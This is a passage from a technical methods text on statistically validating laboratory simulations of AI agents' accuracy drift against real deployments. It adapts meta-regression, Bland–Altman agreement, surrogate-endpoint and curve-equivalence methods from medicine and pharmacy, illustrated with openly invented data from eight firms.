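If the experimenter had named review as the factor to test in advance, a permutation test could measure how surprising the result is by reassigning the "reviewed" labels among the firms and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are 70 ways to choose four reviewed firms out of eight, and only two of them separate the results completely, one in each direction. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

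If the experimenter chose to split the firms by review after seeing the drift figures, the split is almost no evidence that review matters. Dividing eight values from a normal distribution into the lowest four and the highest four removes, on average, about 65% of the sum of squared distances from the mean. The split in the invented data removes 62%. An experimenter could therefore get a residual τ of about 1.5 even if review made no difference, by finding something the four lowest firms had in common.

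Such a coincidence isn't hard to find. If the experimenter had recorded 20 independent characteristics, each unrelated to drift and each dividing the firms four and four, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one separated the results perfectly.

Thompson and Higgins (2002) call this kind of data dredging the main pitfall of meta-regression and say that researchers can avoid it only by specifying the characteristics in advance. That is difficult in medicine, where the trials usually exist before anyone reviews them. In another 2002 paper, Higgins calls the idea of specifying characteristics in advance ill-defined for such reviews. Drift researchers can do it more easily because almost none of the field data exist yet. They can preregister their choice by publishing a dated plan before they collect any results.

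The plan has to define the characteristic exactly. If firms check 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% of their agents' work, an experimenter who can decide later what counts as "regular" review can still choose a cutoff to suit the outcomes. Cochrane allows researchers to explore an important characteristic they overlooked, provided they label the analysis as unplanned.

The plan must also state which group the laboratory experiment represents. With a standard error of 1 point, a laboratory mean between 0.9 and 7.6 would pass against the reviewed firms, and one between 6.4 and 13.1 would pass against the unreviewed firms. An experimenter who could choose the group after seeing the result could pass with any mean from 0.9 to 13.1. The range without the split was 0.3 to 13.7, so splitting the firms would then make the test only slightly stricter.

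#### How many characteristics the data can support

Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and repeats the usual advice to have at least ten for each characteristic examined. By that standard, eight firms are too few to examine even one characteristic. Uneven groups limit the analysis further. If only one of the eight firms lacked review, the permutation test could never give a p-value below 1/8, or 0.125, however badly that firm's agent drifted.

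Using too many characteristics can make them seem to explain more than they do. Harbord and Higgins analysed ten trials of exercise as a treatment for depression, using five trial characteristics. The estimate of residual τ² fell to zero, so the five seemed to explain all the differences between trials, and an overall test gave p = 0.046. But after a permutation test that allowed for examining five characteristics together, the smallest p-value was 0.089, for whether a trial had appeared as an abstract or a full article. In a drift study, the same result would suggest a very strict margin on weak evidence.

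Meta-regression worked better in another of their examples. Across 28 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, the size of the reduction in cholesterol explained 69% of the variance between trials in the effect on heart disease. That analysis had more trials, and there was an obvious reason to expect the relationship.

Even one preregistered characteristic can produce a false finding if the experimenter uses the wrong test. Higgins and Thompson (2004) found that standard methods give far too many false positives when studies are few, characteristics are many and real differences remain. Viechtbauer, López-López and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses under each of 135 conditions. The standard test usually gave too many false positives because it treats the estimate of τ² as exact.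 The permutation test and the Knapp–Hartung method, which uses a *t*-distribution and adjusts the standard error, kept the false positive rate close to 5%. For the invented split, the standard test gives p = 0.002 and the Knapp–Hartung method gives p = 0.02.

A reliable test can still miss real effects. Viechtbauer and colleagues needed at least 40 studies for about an 80% chance of detecting a characteristic with a modest effect, and up to 80 studies when large unexplained differences remained. In the invented example, if review reduced drift by 3 points and the residual τ was 1.5, the experimenter would need about 12 firms in each group for the same chance of detecting that reduction.

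#### When the characteristic is not the cause

Reviewers are not assigned to firms at random, so a real association between review and drift may be caused by some other difference between the firms. Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants, which might succeed more often when the sibling who donates is of a certain age. This is probably due to the patient's age, which tends to be close to the sibling's.

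When a laboratory has to imitate a group of deployments, it matters whether the characteristic that defines the group causes the difference in drift or only predicts it. Suppose firms with reviewers also give their agents simpler tasks, and the simpler tasks, rather than the reviewers, reduce drift. A laboratory that added a reviewer but kept difficult tasks would fail an equivalence test against the reviewed firms, and the experimenter would wrongly blame the compression of time.

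If agents drift less at firms whose staff are more experienced on average, they do not necessarily drift less when working for experienced people. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* (Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues, 2021) examined 81 medical meta-analyses from 2002 and 2012 and found that 53 were open to this mistake. Fourteen, including some of those 53, had fewer than five studies per characteristic analysed.

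### A broad population or a narrow one

A broad reference population supports a more useful claim. If a laboratory curve matches deployments of an agent across all kinds of firms, a new customer can expect it to be relevant without checking which group they belong to. But the margin is lenient, and it depends on both the mix of firms and how each kind behaves. In the invented data, half the firms have review, which gives a τ² of about 10. If only 10% of real customers had review, the same two groups would give a τ² of about 5 and a mean fall of 9.2 points, and the margin would shrink from about 6.1 to 4.4 points. To make a general claim, an experimenter therefore needs to know roughly how common each kind of deployment is.

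A narrow population allows a stricter test, but the result applies to fewer deployments. A firm with reviewers could not learn what to expect from an experiment that matched unreviewed firms. Narrowing also leaves fewer deployments to estimate from, which can even widen the prediction interval, as it did for the four unreviewed firms alone.

The reference deployments should probably match the laboratory experiment. If every run uses one model version, one memory design and no reviewer, the reference population should be deployments with those features. If the runs include a range of simulated users and tasks, the reference population should include a similar range. The experimenter can make this choice before seeing any results, and for a reason unrelated to whether the experiment passes.

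For readers to judge the choice, a study should report:

- the base model and memory design of each deployment, with the date of every update;
- its tasks, its users, and the amount of human review at the start and after each change;
- how the researchers found each deployment, how many others they invited, and which ones dropped out and why;
- the test and judge they used, with each deployment's drift and standard error;
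- every characteristic they examined, which ones they had preregistered, and the margin with and without the split.

A reader who disagrees with the chosen population can use the individual drift figures to recalculate the margin for another one. A company may be unwilling to publish such details about its customers, but it could give each customer a code and report broad categories, such as "legal work, no regular review".

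## Would comparing each laboratory run with its own deployment work better?

Splitting the invented firms by human review explained some of the differences between them, but not those within each group. A paired design handles the remaining differences by giving every deployment its own laboratory run. The experimenter imitates that deployment's tasks, memory and users, then compares the drift in the run with the drift in the deployment. If accuracy falls by 2 points at one firm and 14 at another, the two runs have to reproduce those falls, and the gap between the firms can no longer be used to justify an error at either. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation also compares predictions with real behaviour case by case, though not over months of use.

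### Testing the differences

The random-effects model now describes the laboratory's errors:

laboratory drift − field drift for deployment *i* = δ + *v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here δ is the laboratory's average error, *v*ᵢ is the amount by which its true error for deployment *i* differs from that average, and *e*ᵢ is the noise from both measurements. The variance of *v*ᵢ is τ_d², where the *d* stands for difference.

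With a variation-based margin, a laboratory result had to fall inside the prediction interval. In the paired design, the interval is the range of errors to expect at a new deployment, and it has to fit inside a consequence-based margin. Suppose a firm can tolerate an error of 5 points in a forecast of its own agent's drift, and the experimenter has built a run for each of the eight invented firms. Each laboratory result has a standard error of 1 point.

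| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 | Firm 6 | Firm 7 | Firm 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the field (points) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Fall in the laboratory (points) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Difference (points) | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

1. The differences add up to −4, so their mean is −0.5.
2. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 42. Dividing by 7 gives a variance of 6.
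3. Noise accounts for 2² + 1² = 5 of this, so τ_d² is 1 and τ_d is 1 point.
4. The squared standard error of the mean is 6/8, or 0.75. The prediction interval is −0.5 ± 2.447 × √(1 + 0.75), or −3.7 to 2.7.

The interval lies inside ±5, so the laboratory passes. The next table compares this laboratory with two useless ones that give the same result for every firm.

| Laboratory | Prediction interval for its error (points) | Result at ±5 |
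|---|---|---|
| Imitates each firm | −3.7 to 2.7 | Passes |
| Always shows no drift | −15.4 to 1.4 | Fails |
| Always shows a fall of 7 points | −8.4 to 8.4 | Fails |

The laboratory with no drift could pass a test using the variation-based margin, like the zero-drift control. The laboratory that always shows a fall of 7 points matches the field average, so it could pass even a capped test of the average. It fails when each run is compared with its own deployment because its result is 5 points too high for one firm and 7 points too low for another. If the firms differed more, both useless laboratories would fail by more.

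Collecting less data no longer helps a laboratory to pass, either. With three pairs and the same estimates, the half-width would be 22 points.

### Limits of agreement

Medical researchers do a similar calculation to decide whether one measuring device can replace another. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) proposed taking the difference between the two readings for each person, then calculating the mean difference plus or minus about two standard deviations. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits of agreement. If differences that large would not matter clinically, the devices can be used interchangeably.

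Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. Among 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by only 2.1 litres per minute on average. But the limits of agreement ran from −79.7 to 75.5, which they considered unacceptable. The correlation was high partly because the people varied so much. It was only 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, though the meters can't have agreed worse in both groups than they did overall. A drift experiment judged by correlation would likewise look better if the firms differed more.

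With 17 people, the limits were uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the lower one ran from −114.3 to −45.1. The formula for these intervals is approximate, and *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) recommends exact methods. *A novel method for the remote measurement of trismus in clinical trials*, a study of how far patients can open their jaws, followed Bland's later advice to collect about 100 observations. That many would estimate each limit to within about 0.34 standard deviations, whereas eight pairs estimate it only to within about 1.4, which is 3.5 points in the invented data.

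#### Which interval should have to fit?

The limits of agreement for the invented data are −0.5 ± 1.96 × √6, or −5.3 to 4.3, so the laboratory narrowly fails. These limits are wider than the prediction interval because they include measurement noise. A firm cares about its agent's true drift rather than the score on one test, so there is good reason to remove the noise. But the result then depends on estimating the noise correctly, and overestimating it makes the test easier to pass. For example, an experimenter who put the noise variance at 6 instead of 5 would get a τ_d of zero and an interval of −2.6 to 1.6.

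The pass is also fragile because eight pairs say little about τ_d, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4.5 points. Methods that allow for this uncertainty give wider intervals:

| Interval for the differences | Range (points) | Inside ±5? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction interval | −3.7 to 2.7 | Yes |
| Prediction interval by Noma and Schwarzer's simulation | −5.2 to 4.2 | Narrowly not |
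| Limits of agreement | −5.3 to 4.3 | Narrowly not |
| 95%/95% tolerance interval | −8.5 to 7.5 | No |

An experimenter has to choose one of these before seeing the results. The standard prediction interval is lenient. Suppose a laboratory has no average error, but its errors vary so much that only 95% of firms are within 5 points. This borderline laboratory would pass about 25% of the time with eight pairs and about 27% with 20. A good laboratory, also with no average error but with a τ_d of 1, would pass about 70% of the time with eight pairs and 93% with 20.

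The tolerance interval is the strict choice. Uncertainty widens the interval, which makes this test harder to pass, as it should, whereas using the interval as the pass mark made the test easier. With the same estimates, the laboratory would need about 30 pairs to pass.

#### When no laboratory could agree

Bland and Altman point out that two methods cannot agree well if either gives inconsistent results. Repeated readings on the same person could differ by about 56 litres per minute with one meter and 43 with the other, so much of the disagreement between the meters came from variation between repeated readings on the same meter.

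Chance may limit agreement on drift in the same way. An agent might store a mistake in its first week and repeat it for months, while an identical agent with the same users never makes that mistake. The experimenter can estimate the effect of chance by repeating one firm's laboratory run many times. If true drift varies between those runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the real deployment is one draw from a similar distribution, even a perfect laboratory average would differ from the deployment's drift by more than 5 points about 10% of the time. Collecting more data would not change that.

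Repeating a laboratory run for the same deployment does not add a pair, just as repeated readings of one agent do not add deployments. In *Equivalence Testing for Functional Data with an Application to Comparing Pulmonary Function*, Fogarty and Small (2014) compared two lung devices on the same 453 breaths, but treated the 16 people who produced them, rather than the breaths, as the sample from a larger population.

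A laboratory may also reproduce mild drift but underestimate severe drift. In the invented data, the laboratory's largest error was for the firm with the largest fall, though one firm is weak evidence and noise probably exaggerated that fall. The usual check is to plot the difference between each pair of measurements against their average. Taffé (2022), in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*, warns that if the noise varies with the level measured, such a plot can show a trend where there is no bias, or hide a real bias. Taffé also allows the tolerance to grow with the level measured, which would suit a firm that could accept a larger error in a forecast of 30 points than in one of 3.

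### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

A laboratory run is meant to give an early answer to a question that would otherwise take months. Cancer researchers have the same aim when they use a surrogate endpoint, such as the time until a tumour grows, in place of survival. To check a surrogate, they need trials that measured both the surrogate and survival.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, treat each trial as a pair: the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. If these true effects have variances *d*_aa and *d*_bb across trials and covariance *d*_ab, the share of variation in the true outcome's effects that the surrogate predicts is

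*R*² = *d*_ab² / (*d*_aa × *d*_bb)

In the invented drift data, the variances after removing noise are 7.9 for the laboratory and 10 for the field, and the covariance is 8.4, so *R*² is about 0.90. Like a correlation, *R*² depends on how much the firms differ. If the field variance were 2.5 and the prediction errors stayed the same size, *R*² would be about 0.62. A prediction error measured in points and compared with a fixed margin is easier to interpret.

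The method has an advantage over a test of the differences because it fits a line through the pairs. A laboratory that always showed half the real drift could therefore still give good forecasts after a correction. The experimenter would have to check the correction on new deployments, because a line fitted to eight firms will fit those eight better than it fits a new one.

#### Too few trials

Buyse and colleagues had four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, too few for their method, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre. This gave them 50 units with between 2 and 274 patients each. *R*² was about 0.94. They also show that a single trial can't provide a prediction interval. In simulations with ten trials, their software could fit the full model in 82% of runs when trials differed a lot and 44% when they differed little.

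*Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* (Paoletti, Lewsley and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 later ovarian cancer trials with 11,029 patients and found a lower *R*² of 0.24. Leaving out one trial with poor follow-up raised it to 0.66. The newer trials tested a wider range of treatments, and most had almost no effect, which left little variation to predict. But the four original trials had all compared the same two drug combinations, so dividing them into centres could not show whether the relationship would hold for other treatments. Dividing one company's agent into departments would have the same weakness.

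A surrogate can also predict how individual patients will do without predicting a drug's effect in a trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 breast cancer trials in which patients with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment did much better later. Yet a drug's effect on how many patients reached that state barely predicted its effect on later outcomes (*R*² = 0.03). In a drift study, the laboratory agent might fail on the same kinds of task as the real agent at every firm, but the experiment might still not predict which firms will see the most drift.

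### What pairing costs

To imitate a deployment, the experimenter needs its history: what users asked, which files the agent read, what its memory contained at installation, and when anyone changed the model or the tools. A variation-based margin requires only each firm's drift and standard error. The history may include customers' personal details or trade secrets, and removing them could also remove what causes drift. A firm could instead run the laboratory experiment on its own computers and release only the laboratory and deployment drift figures, but outsiders would then have to trust that it followed the procedure.

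Medical researchers have struggled to obtain records even with established rules for sharing them. Paoletti and colleagues contacted the investigators of 37 trials and got patient data for 17. Some of the others refused, some did not reply, and some said the data were no longer available.

Detailed records also make it possible to copy the drift into the laboratory run by accident. If the experimenter loads the deployed agent's memory from week 12, the laboratory agent inherits the drift instead of developing it. The run should start with the memory from installation and receive only what the users and the outside world supplied. Even these inputs partly depend on the deployed agent's behavior, because users respond to what it does. A customer's complaint in week 8 may reveal a mistake that the deployed agent made in week 7 and that the laboratory agent may not have made.

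Replaying the full 12 weeks tests whether compressing time changes the result, but not whether the laboratory can forecast drift, because a firm with 12 weeks of records already knows how its agent drifted. To test forecasting, the experimenter has to build the run from the first week or two of records and simulate the rest. This is harder because the simulation may get the firm's future work wrong as well as the agent's response to it.

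### Deployments held out in advance

An experimenter who knows a firm's result can easily tune the laboratory until its result matches. Suppose a laboratory's results vary as much as the firms' results do but are unrelated to the firm it is imitating. It would rarely pass the paired test. But if the experimenter tried five settings for each of the eight firms and kept the one whose result was closest to the firm's, it would usually pass.

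The remedy is to develop the method on one set of deployments, fix every setting, and then test it on others whose drift nobody has used for tuning. All the pass rates above assume that the test pairs were held out in this way. If only eight firms are available, using four for development leaves four for the test. With the same estimates, the half-width then grows from 3.2 points to 6.8, which is too wide to pass with a margin of ±5 points.

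Researchers with few trials often hold out one at a time instead. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, build a surrogate that predicts infection from patients' antibody levels and other characteristics. To choose how to combine several prediction models, they fit each one to all but one of their COVID-19 vaccine trials and test it on the trial left out, so that the choice doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any single trial. In simulations with 6 trials, their confidence intervals for how well such a surrogate works contained the true value too rarely. With 12 or 24 trials, the intervals from one of their two main methods contained it at close to the stated rate.

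Checking a prediction against a held-out result requires allowing for the noise in that result. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* does this by adding the left-out trial's measurement error to the prediction. For example, leaving out the invented firm with the 14-point fall gives a prediction interval of ±2.2 points for the laboratory's true error. The measured error at that firm was −4 points, which looks like a failed prediction. Including the noise of that comparison widens the interval to ±6.1 points, and the measured error falls inside it.

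Results that fall inside the predicted range are not enough for success, either. Paoletti and colleagues tested their predictions on 16 trials whose patient data they had not received. The published results of 14 fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* predicted that chemotherapy would cut the death rate by 47% in an outside trial, with an interval from 17% to 66%. The trial found a cut of 62%, but a cut of only 20% would also have fallen inside the interval. A drift study has to show both that held-out results fall inside the intervals and that the intervals fit inside the margin.

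The safest version is to deposit a dated forecast for each held-out firm before its week-12 test, without showing it to the firm. A firm that learns of a forecast 10-point fall may bring in reviewers and prevent the fall, making a good forecast look wrong. Similarly, doctors who see a poor result on a surrogate endpoint may switch to a stronger treatment, which weakens the link between the surrogate and survival.

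Success on held-out deployments shows only that the method works for similar deployments. In advanced colorectal cancer, the *R*² for one surrogate fell from 0.98 in 10 older trials to 0.46 in 22 newer ones. One reason may be better treatments for patients whose cancer had already progressed. A new base model or memory design could change the relationship between laboratory and deployment results just as much, so a developer would need new pairs of laboratory runs and deployments after a major update.

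### When pairing is impossible

If a firm has deleted its agent's history or won't let anyone use it, but can still report the agent's drift and a few broad characteristics of the deployment, the experimenter can pair laboratory runs with groups of deployments instead of individual ones. In the invented data, the average fall was 4.25 points at firms with human review and 9.75 points at firms without it. Suppose the laboratory runs show a fall of 4 points with a simulated reviewer and 9 points without one, each with a standard error of 0.5. The 90% intervals for the differences between laboratory and deployments are about −2.9 to 2.4 with review and −3.4 to 1.9 without it, so both lie within the ±5 margin. If the laboratory runs showed a fall of 7 points in both conditions, both comparisons would narrowly fail. This tests whether the laboratory reproduces the effect of review, but not whether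 it can accurately forecast drift at any one firm.

If the experimenter has only a list of drift figures, a variation-based margin with a cap is the best remaining option for a claim about the average. Without a cap, the spread between deployments is more useful for rejecting a laboratory than for approving one. For example, if a laboratory precisely measured a 25-point fall, far outside the eight firms' range of −1.4 to 15.4, that would be good evidence that something in the experiment was unrealistic.

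## How does a margin for one number become a margin for a whole drift curve?

The margins so far apply only to the drift after 12 weeks. A compressed experiment can match real deployments at that point and still be wrong about the earlier weeks. A company that wants to know when to bring in human reviewers needs the whole drift curve, so the experimenter needs a margin for every week.

### A starting level and a slope for each deployment

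The random-effects model extends to time by giving each deployment its own straight line:

score of deployment *i* in week *t* = (α + *a*ᵢ) − (β + *b*ᵢ) × *t* + *e*ᵢₜ

Here α is the average starting accuracy and β the average weekly fall. Deployment *i* starts *a*ᵢ points above or below the average and falls *b*ᵢ points a week faster or slower than the average, and *e*ᵢₜ is measurement error. If *a* and *b* have variances σₐ² and σ_b² and covariance σ_ab, the true scores in week *t* have variance

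σₐ² − 2*t*σ_ab + *t*²σ_b²

The spread of scores can therefore shrink before it grows, for example if agents that start out more accurate also deteriorate faster. Drift is simpler because subtracting the starting score removes *a*ᵢ. The standard deviation of true drift in week *t* is then σ_b × *t*, so the margin of 1.96τ widens in proportion to time.

In the invented data from eight firms, accuracy falls by 7 points on average over 12 weeks, and τ is 3.16. If each agent's accuracy falls in a straight line, the mean slope is 0.58 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The table shows which laboratory results would pass if the experimenter had measured enough firms to know the mean and standard deviation exactly.

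| Week | Mean fall (points) | τ (points) | Accepted range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.11 | 0.5 to 8.8 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 3.16 | 0.8 to 13.2 |

The margin is widest in the late weeks, which makes them the easiest to match. For example, a laboratory curve that is 3 points too high every week falls outside the range for the first five weeks and inside it from week 6. But the late weeks are also when the agent has changed most, and probably when users care most about errors. A 5-point cap on the margin would begin to take effect in week 10.

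In weeks 1 to 3, by contrast, even a perfect laboratory would fail if its standard error were 1 point, because its 90% interval would extend 1.6 points either side of its result, more than the whole margin. The experimenter could start the comparison in week 4, or fit a line to all the weekly results and compare slopes, but has to choose before seeing the data.

Weekly tests make the estimate of each firm's slope more precise. Thirteen tests, from installation to week 12, would reduce the standard error of a firm's 12-week fall from 2 points to about 1.3 if the line is straight and the weekly errors are independent. But they don't help rule out a useless laboratory. If every deployment follows a straight line, the mean drift and the margin grow in proportion, so a precise zero-drift control that passes in week 12 would pass in every other week.

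### Bands for whole curves

Joining the weekly ranges makes a pointwise band. In any one week, 95% of real deployments lie inside it, but fewer may stay inside for all 12 weeks. If the weeks were independent, only 0.95¹², or 54%, would. Nearly half of real deployments would then fail a test that required a laboratory's drift curve to stay inside the band every week.

Weeks are not independent, because an agent that has deteriorated unusually far by week 7 will probably still be unusual in week 8. If every deployment drifted in a perfectly straight line, each would be either inside the band every week or outside it every week, so 95% would stay inside throughout. The share of real deployments that stay inside throughout should be between the 54% expected if weeks were independent and 95%.

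A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain 95% of whole curves. To construct one, the experimenter can:

1. Simulate thousands of drift curves from the fitted model, including how the weeks are correlated.
2. Record, for each curve, the largest number of standard deviations by which it departs from the mean in any week.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these numbers in place of 1.96.

The multiplier is still 1.96 if the drift curves are straight lines, but it rises to 2.86 if the 12 weeks are independent. That would widen the accepted range in week 12 to between −2.0 and 16.0 points, and zero drift would then lie inside the band in every week. An experimenter who assumes independence to be on the safe side therefore gets a band that a laboratory can pass without reproducing any drift.

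An equivalence test with a fixed band limits false acceptances without this widening, as Fogarty and Small prove. If the true difference between two curves is outside the band at some moment, the curves can pass overall only if they pass at that moment, which a 5% test allows at most 5% of the time. Requiring them to pass at every other moment too can't raise that rate. Widening the band instead protects real deployments from failing the test.

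### A smooth line among sudden steps

A curve can stay inside either kind of band and still have the wrong shape. Suppose each invented agent stays unchanged until its whole fall happens in a single week, which is equally likely to be any of the 12. By week 6, half the agents have fallen, so the average fall is 3.5 points. The average fall across all firms grows in a straight line to 7 points by week 12, although no firm's agent declines gradually.

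A laboratory agent that declines steadily by 0.58 points a week would be exactly in the middle of the band. Worse, the band is now very wide, because in most weeks some agents have fallen and others have not. In week 6, τ is about 4.2 points, instead of the 1.6 it would be if the agents declined in straight lines. Even an agent with no drift would stay inside the band until week 12.

The difference matters to a company because it can watch a steady decline and bring in reviewers in time, but a sudden fall comes without warning. Sudden falls are plausible, since the agent that Zhu and colleagues followed abruptly lost a user's favourite brand.

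One remedy is to set margins on features of the curve. The experimenter calculates each feature for every deployment, then estimates its mean and τ as for any other number. The next table compares the stepped deployments with the steady laboratory line.

| Feature | Stepped deployments | Steady laboratory line |
|---|---|---|
| Onset: first week in which the fall reaches 2 points | Any week from 1 to 12 | Week 4 |
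| Rate: slope of the best-fitting line | 0.58 points a week on average | 0.58 points a week |
| Largest jump: biggest weekly fall as a share of the total | 100% | 8% |
| Final level: fall by week 12 | 7 points on average | 7 points |

Only the largest jump shows the mismatch. Measuring it as a share of the total fall helps, because jumps measured in points would vary as much as the falls do. The accepted range in points would be 0.8 to 13.2, which barely excludes the line's largest jump of 0.58. But the share is useless for an agent that hardly drifts, because the jump is then divided by a total fall close to zero.

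The experimenter also has to calculate features from individual laboratory runs, because averaging 20 runs that each jump in a different week produces a smooth curve, just as averaging firms does. Noise also creates false jumps. If each weekly change has a standard error of 2 points, a perfectly stable agent will typically show a largest weekly fall of more than 3 points over 12 weeks. Laboratory and field tests therefore need to be the same size and follow the same schedule, or drift will look more abrupt wherever the measurements are noisier.

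Some agents may never reach the threshold for onset. Leaving them out would make drift look earlier than it is, so the experimenter should record their onset as "after week 12" and use a method that can handle such results.

If a laboratory has to pass the tests on all four features, the chance of accepting one that is wrong on any feature is still at most 5% when the margins are fixed. Margins estimated from the data can shift the error rate away from 5%, as Wang and colleagues found, and with drift they can make the test too lenient. Requiring all four passes also makes a good laboratory more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all four only 66% of the time. If the experimenter may instead pick whichever feature matched, a laboratory that is wrong on all four has up to a 19% chance of passing at least one of four independent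 tests.

*Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette, 2019) presents a similar test, which compares how two groups of patients respond to increasing doses of a drug. One of its models describes each curve with four numbers: the response without the drug, the maximum effect, the steepness, and the dose that produces half the maximum effect. With time in place of dose, these would be the starting level, the eventual fall, how abruptly it happens, and the week by which half of it has happened.

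To check whether two curves share some of these numbers, they require every difference to be smaller than a margin. They use one margin for all the numbers, which wouldn't suit drift, because a difference of 2 weeks is not comparable to a difference of 2 points.

### Three published ways to compare curves

#### Bands for two lung devices

Fogarty and Small wanted to know whether a camera-based device that measures breathing without touching the patient could replace a spirometer, the standard instrument that people breathe into. They rescaled each breath to the same length and compared the volume of air at 25 points. In their model, each of the 16 people has a typical curve, and individual breaths vary around it.

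Their band for the average difference was narrowest in the middle of a breath, at ±0.10 on their scale, and widest at the ends, at ±0.20. They chose this shape because the moments around maximum volume matter most for diagnosis. The widths were only illustrative, and they say lung specialists should set the real ones. A drift experimenter could likewise make a consequence-based band narrowest around the week when a company has to decide about human review. A variation-based band is narrow only where deployments happen to differ little.

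The two devices' average curves passed. Fogarty and Small also required the devices to show similar variation from breath to breath and from person to person, and neither comparison passed. For variation between people, a second analysis gave only an 18% probability that the ratio of the two devices' variances stayed within its band throughout the breath. They attribute this to a lack of data, which is unsurprising with 16 people. A drift study with eight firms could have the same trouble showing that laboratory runs vary as much as deployments do.

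They accept that less variation between breaths may be an advantage in a measuring device. It would not be an advantage in a drift experiment meant to reproduce the differences between firms. They also suggest, as future work, a band for how quickly the difference between two curves changes. That could help detect sudden steps if the experimenter applied it to single deployments instead of averages.

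#### One distance between two curves

Dette and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single distance, either the largest gap between two curves or the squared gap added up over the whole range. Their test has four steps:

1. Fit a curve to each group and calculate the distance between them.
2. If the distance is below the margin, refit both curves so that they are exactly one margin apart.
3. Simulate new data from the refitted curves many times, and calculate the distance each time.
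4. Declare equivalence if the observed distance is smaller than all but the lowest 5% of the simulated ones.

They tried it on 369 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, comparing men and women across five doses. The largest gap in the pain score was 0.178, for patients on placebo, which was about half the margin of 0.35. To pass, the gap had to be below 0.158 at the 5% level or below 0.197 at the 10% level, so the curves passed only at the 10% level.

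The method is still more powerful than requiring a confidence band to stay inside the margin at every dose. In one simulation with 50 patients per group and two identical curves, it declared equivalence 46% of the time, compared with 16% for the older band method. An experimenter who requires a pass in all 12 weeks would lose power for the same reason.

The largest gap can be too strict a measure. In *Comparing regression curves*, Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023) point out that it can reject two curves that are close everywhere except in a small region, and they use the area between the curves instead. Suppose a real agent drops by 7 points in week 5 and the laboratory agent drops by the same amount in week 7. The largest gap is 7 points, but the average gap over 12 weeks is only 1.2. With a margin of ±5 points, the laboratory agent fails on the largest gap but could pass on the area.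 The largest gap is the better guide for a company that needs two weeks to hire reviewers, because the laboratory agent shows the drop two weeks late.

All these tests assume two curves with independent errors around each. They would suit a comparison of one laboratory run with one deployment if those errors were independent. If an experimenter pooled eight firms into a single field curve, the tests would treat the differences between firms as ordinary noise, which is another form of pseudoreplication.

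#### Dissolving tablets

Drug makers measure how quickly a tablet releases its drug by stirring it in liquid and recording the percentage dissolved at, for example, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. After changing a manufacturing process, they compare the new curve with the old one. The usual measure, in FDA's *Dissolution Testing of Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), is the similarity factor:

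*f*₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + *D*²))

where *D*² is the average squared difference between the two curves, in percentage points. Identical curves score 100, and a score above 50 counts as similar. A score of exactly 50 requires 1 + *D*² to equal 100, so the rule amounts to a fixed margin of 9.95 points for *D*.

That margin would be useless for the invented drift data, because a laboratory with no drift would pass easily. Over 12 weekly tests, it differs from the average firm by a *D* of 4.3 points, which gives it a score of 68.

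Averaging over time can also hide a mismatch when it includes uninformative measurements. The FDA allows only one measurement after both products have released 85% of the drug, since nearly finished curves are bound to look alike. Including weeks before any agent has started to drift would shrink the average difference in the same way.

Hoffelder, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *EFSPI CMCSNE SIG position on the 'Expected f2'*, note that a decision based on the score alone doesn't control the rate of false acceptances. They mainly criticise a variant that adds a noise term to *D*², which the European Medicines Agency adopted in 2025 for noisy data. When they compared a very variable set of measurements with itself, the ordinary score was 100, but the lower confidence limit for the variant was 43 under one reading of its formula and 35 under another, so the product failed the test against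 itself. Most of the group work for drug companies, which would benefit from an easier test, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A drift experimenter who added noise to the distance in this way could reject a laboratory whose drift matched the deployment's exactly.

For products that vary more within a batch, the FDA suggests basing the margin on how much approved reference batches differ from one another. The company accepts the new product if the upper end of a 90% interval for its distance from the reference is within that margin. *Statistical comparison of quality attributes* (2024) justifies such margins, when nobody knows how much deviation is tolerable, on the grounds that a product already on the market is presumably within acceptable bounds. But the fact that an AI agent is in use doesn't show that it is within acceptable bounds.

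The distance accounts for how measurements at different times vary together, so it can detect some wrong shapes that a band misses. If all real deployments followed straight lines, a laboratory curve with a sudden step would be very far from them, even if it stayed inside the band. But if the real deployments had steps and the laboratory curve were a smooth line equal to their average, its distance would be zero. The method also requires more curves than time points, so eight firms are too few for a usable estimate of how 12 weekly results vary together.

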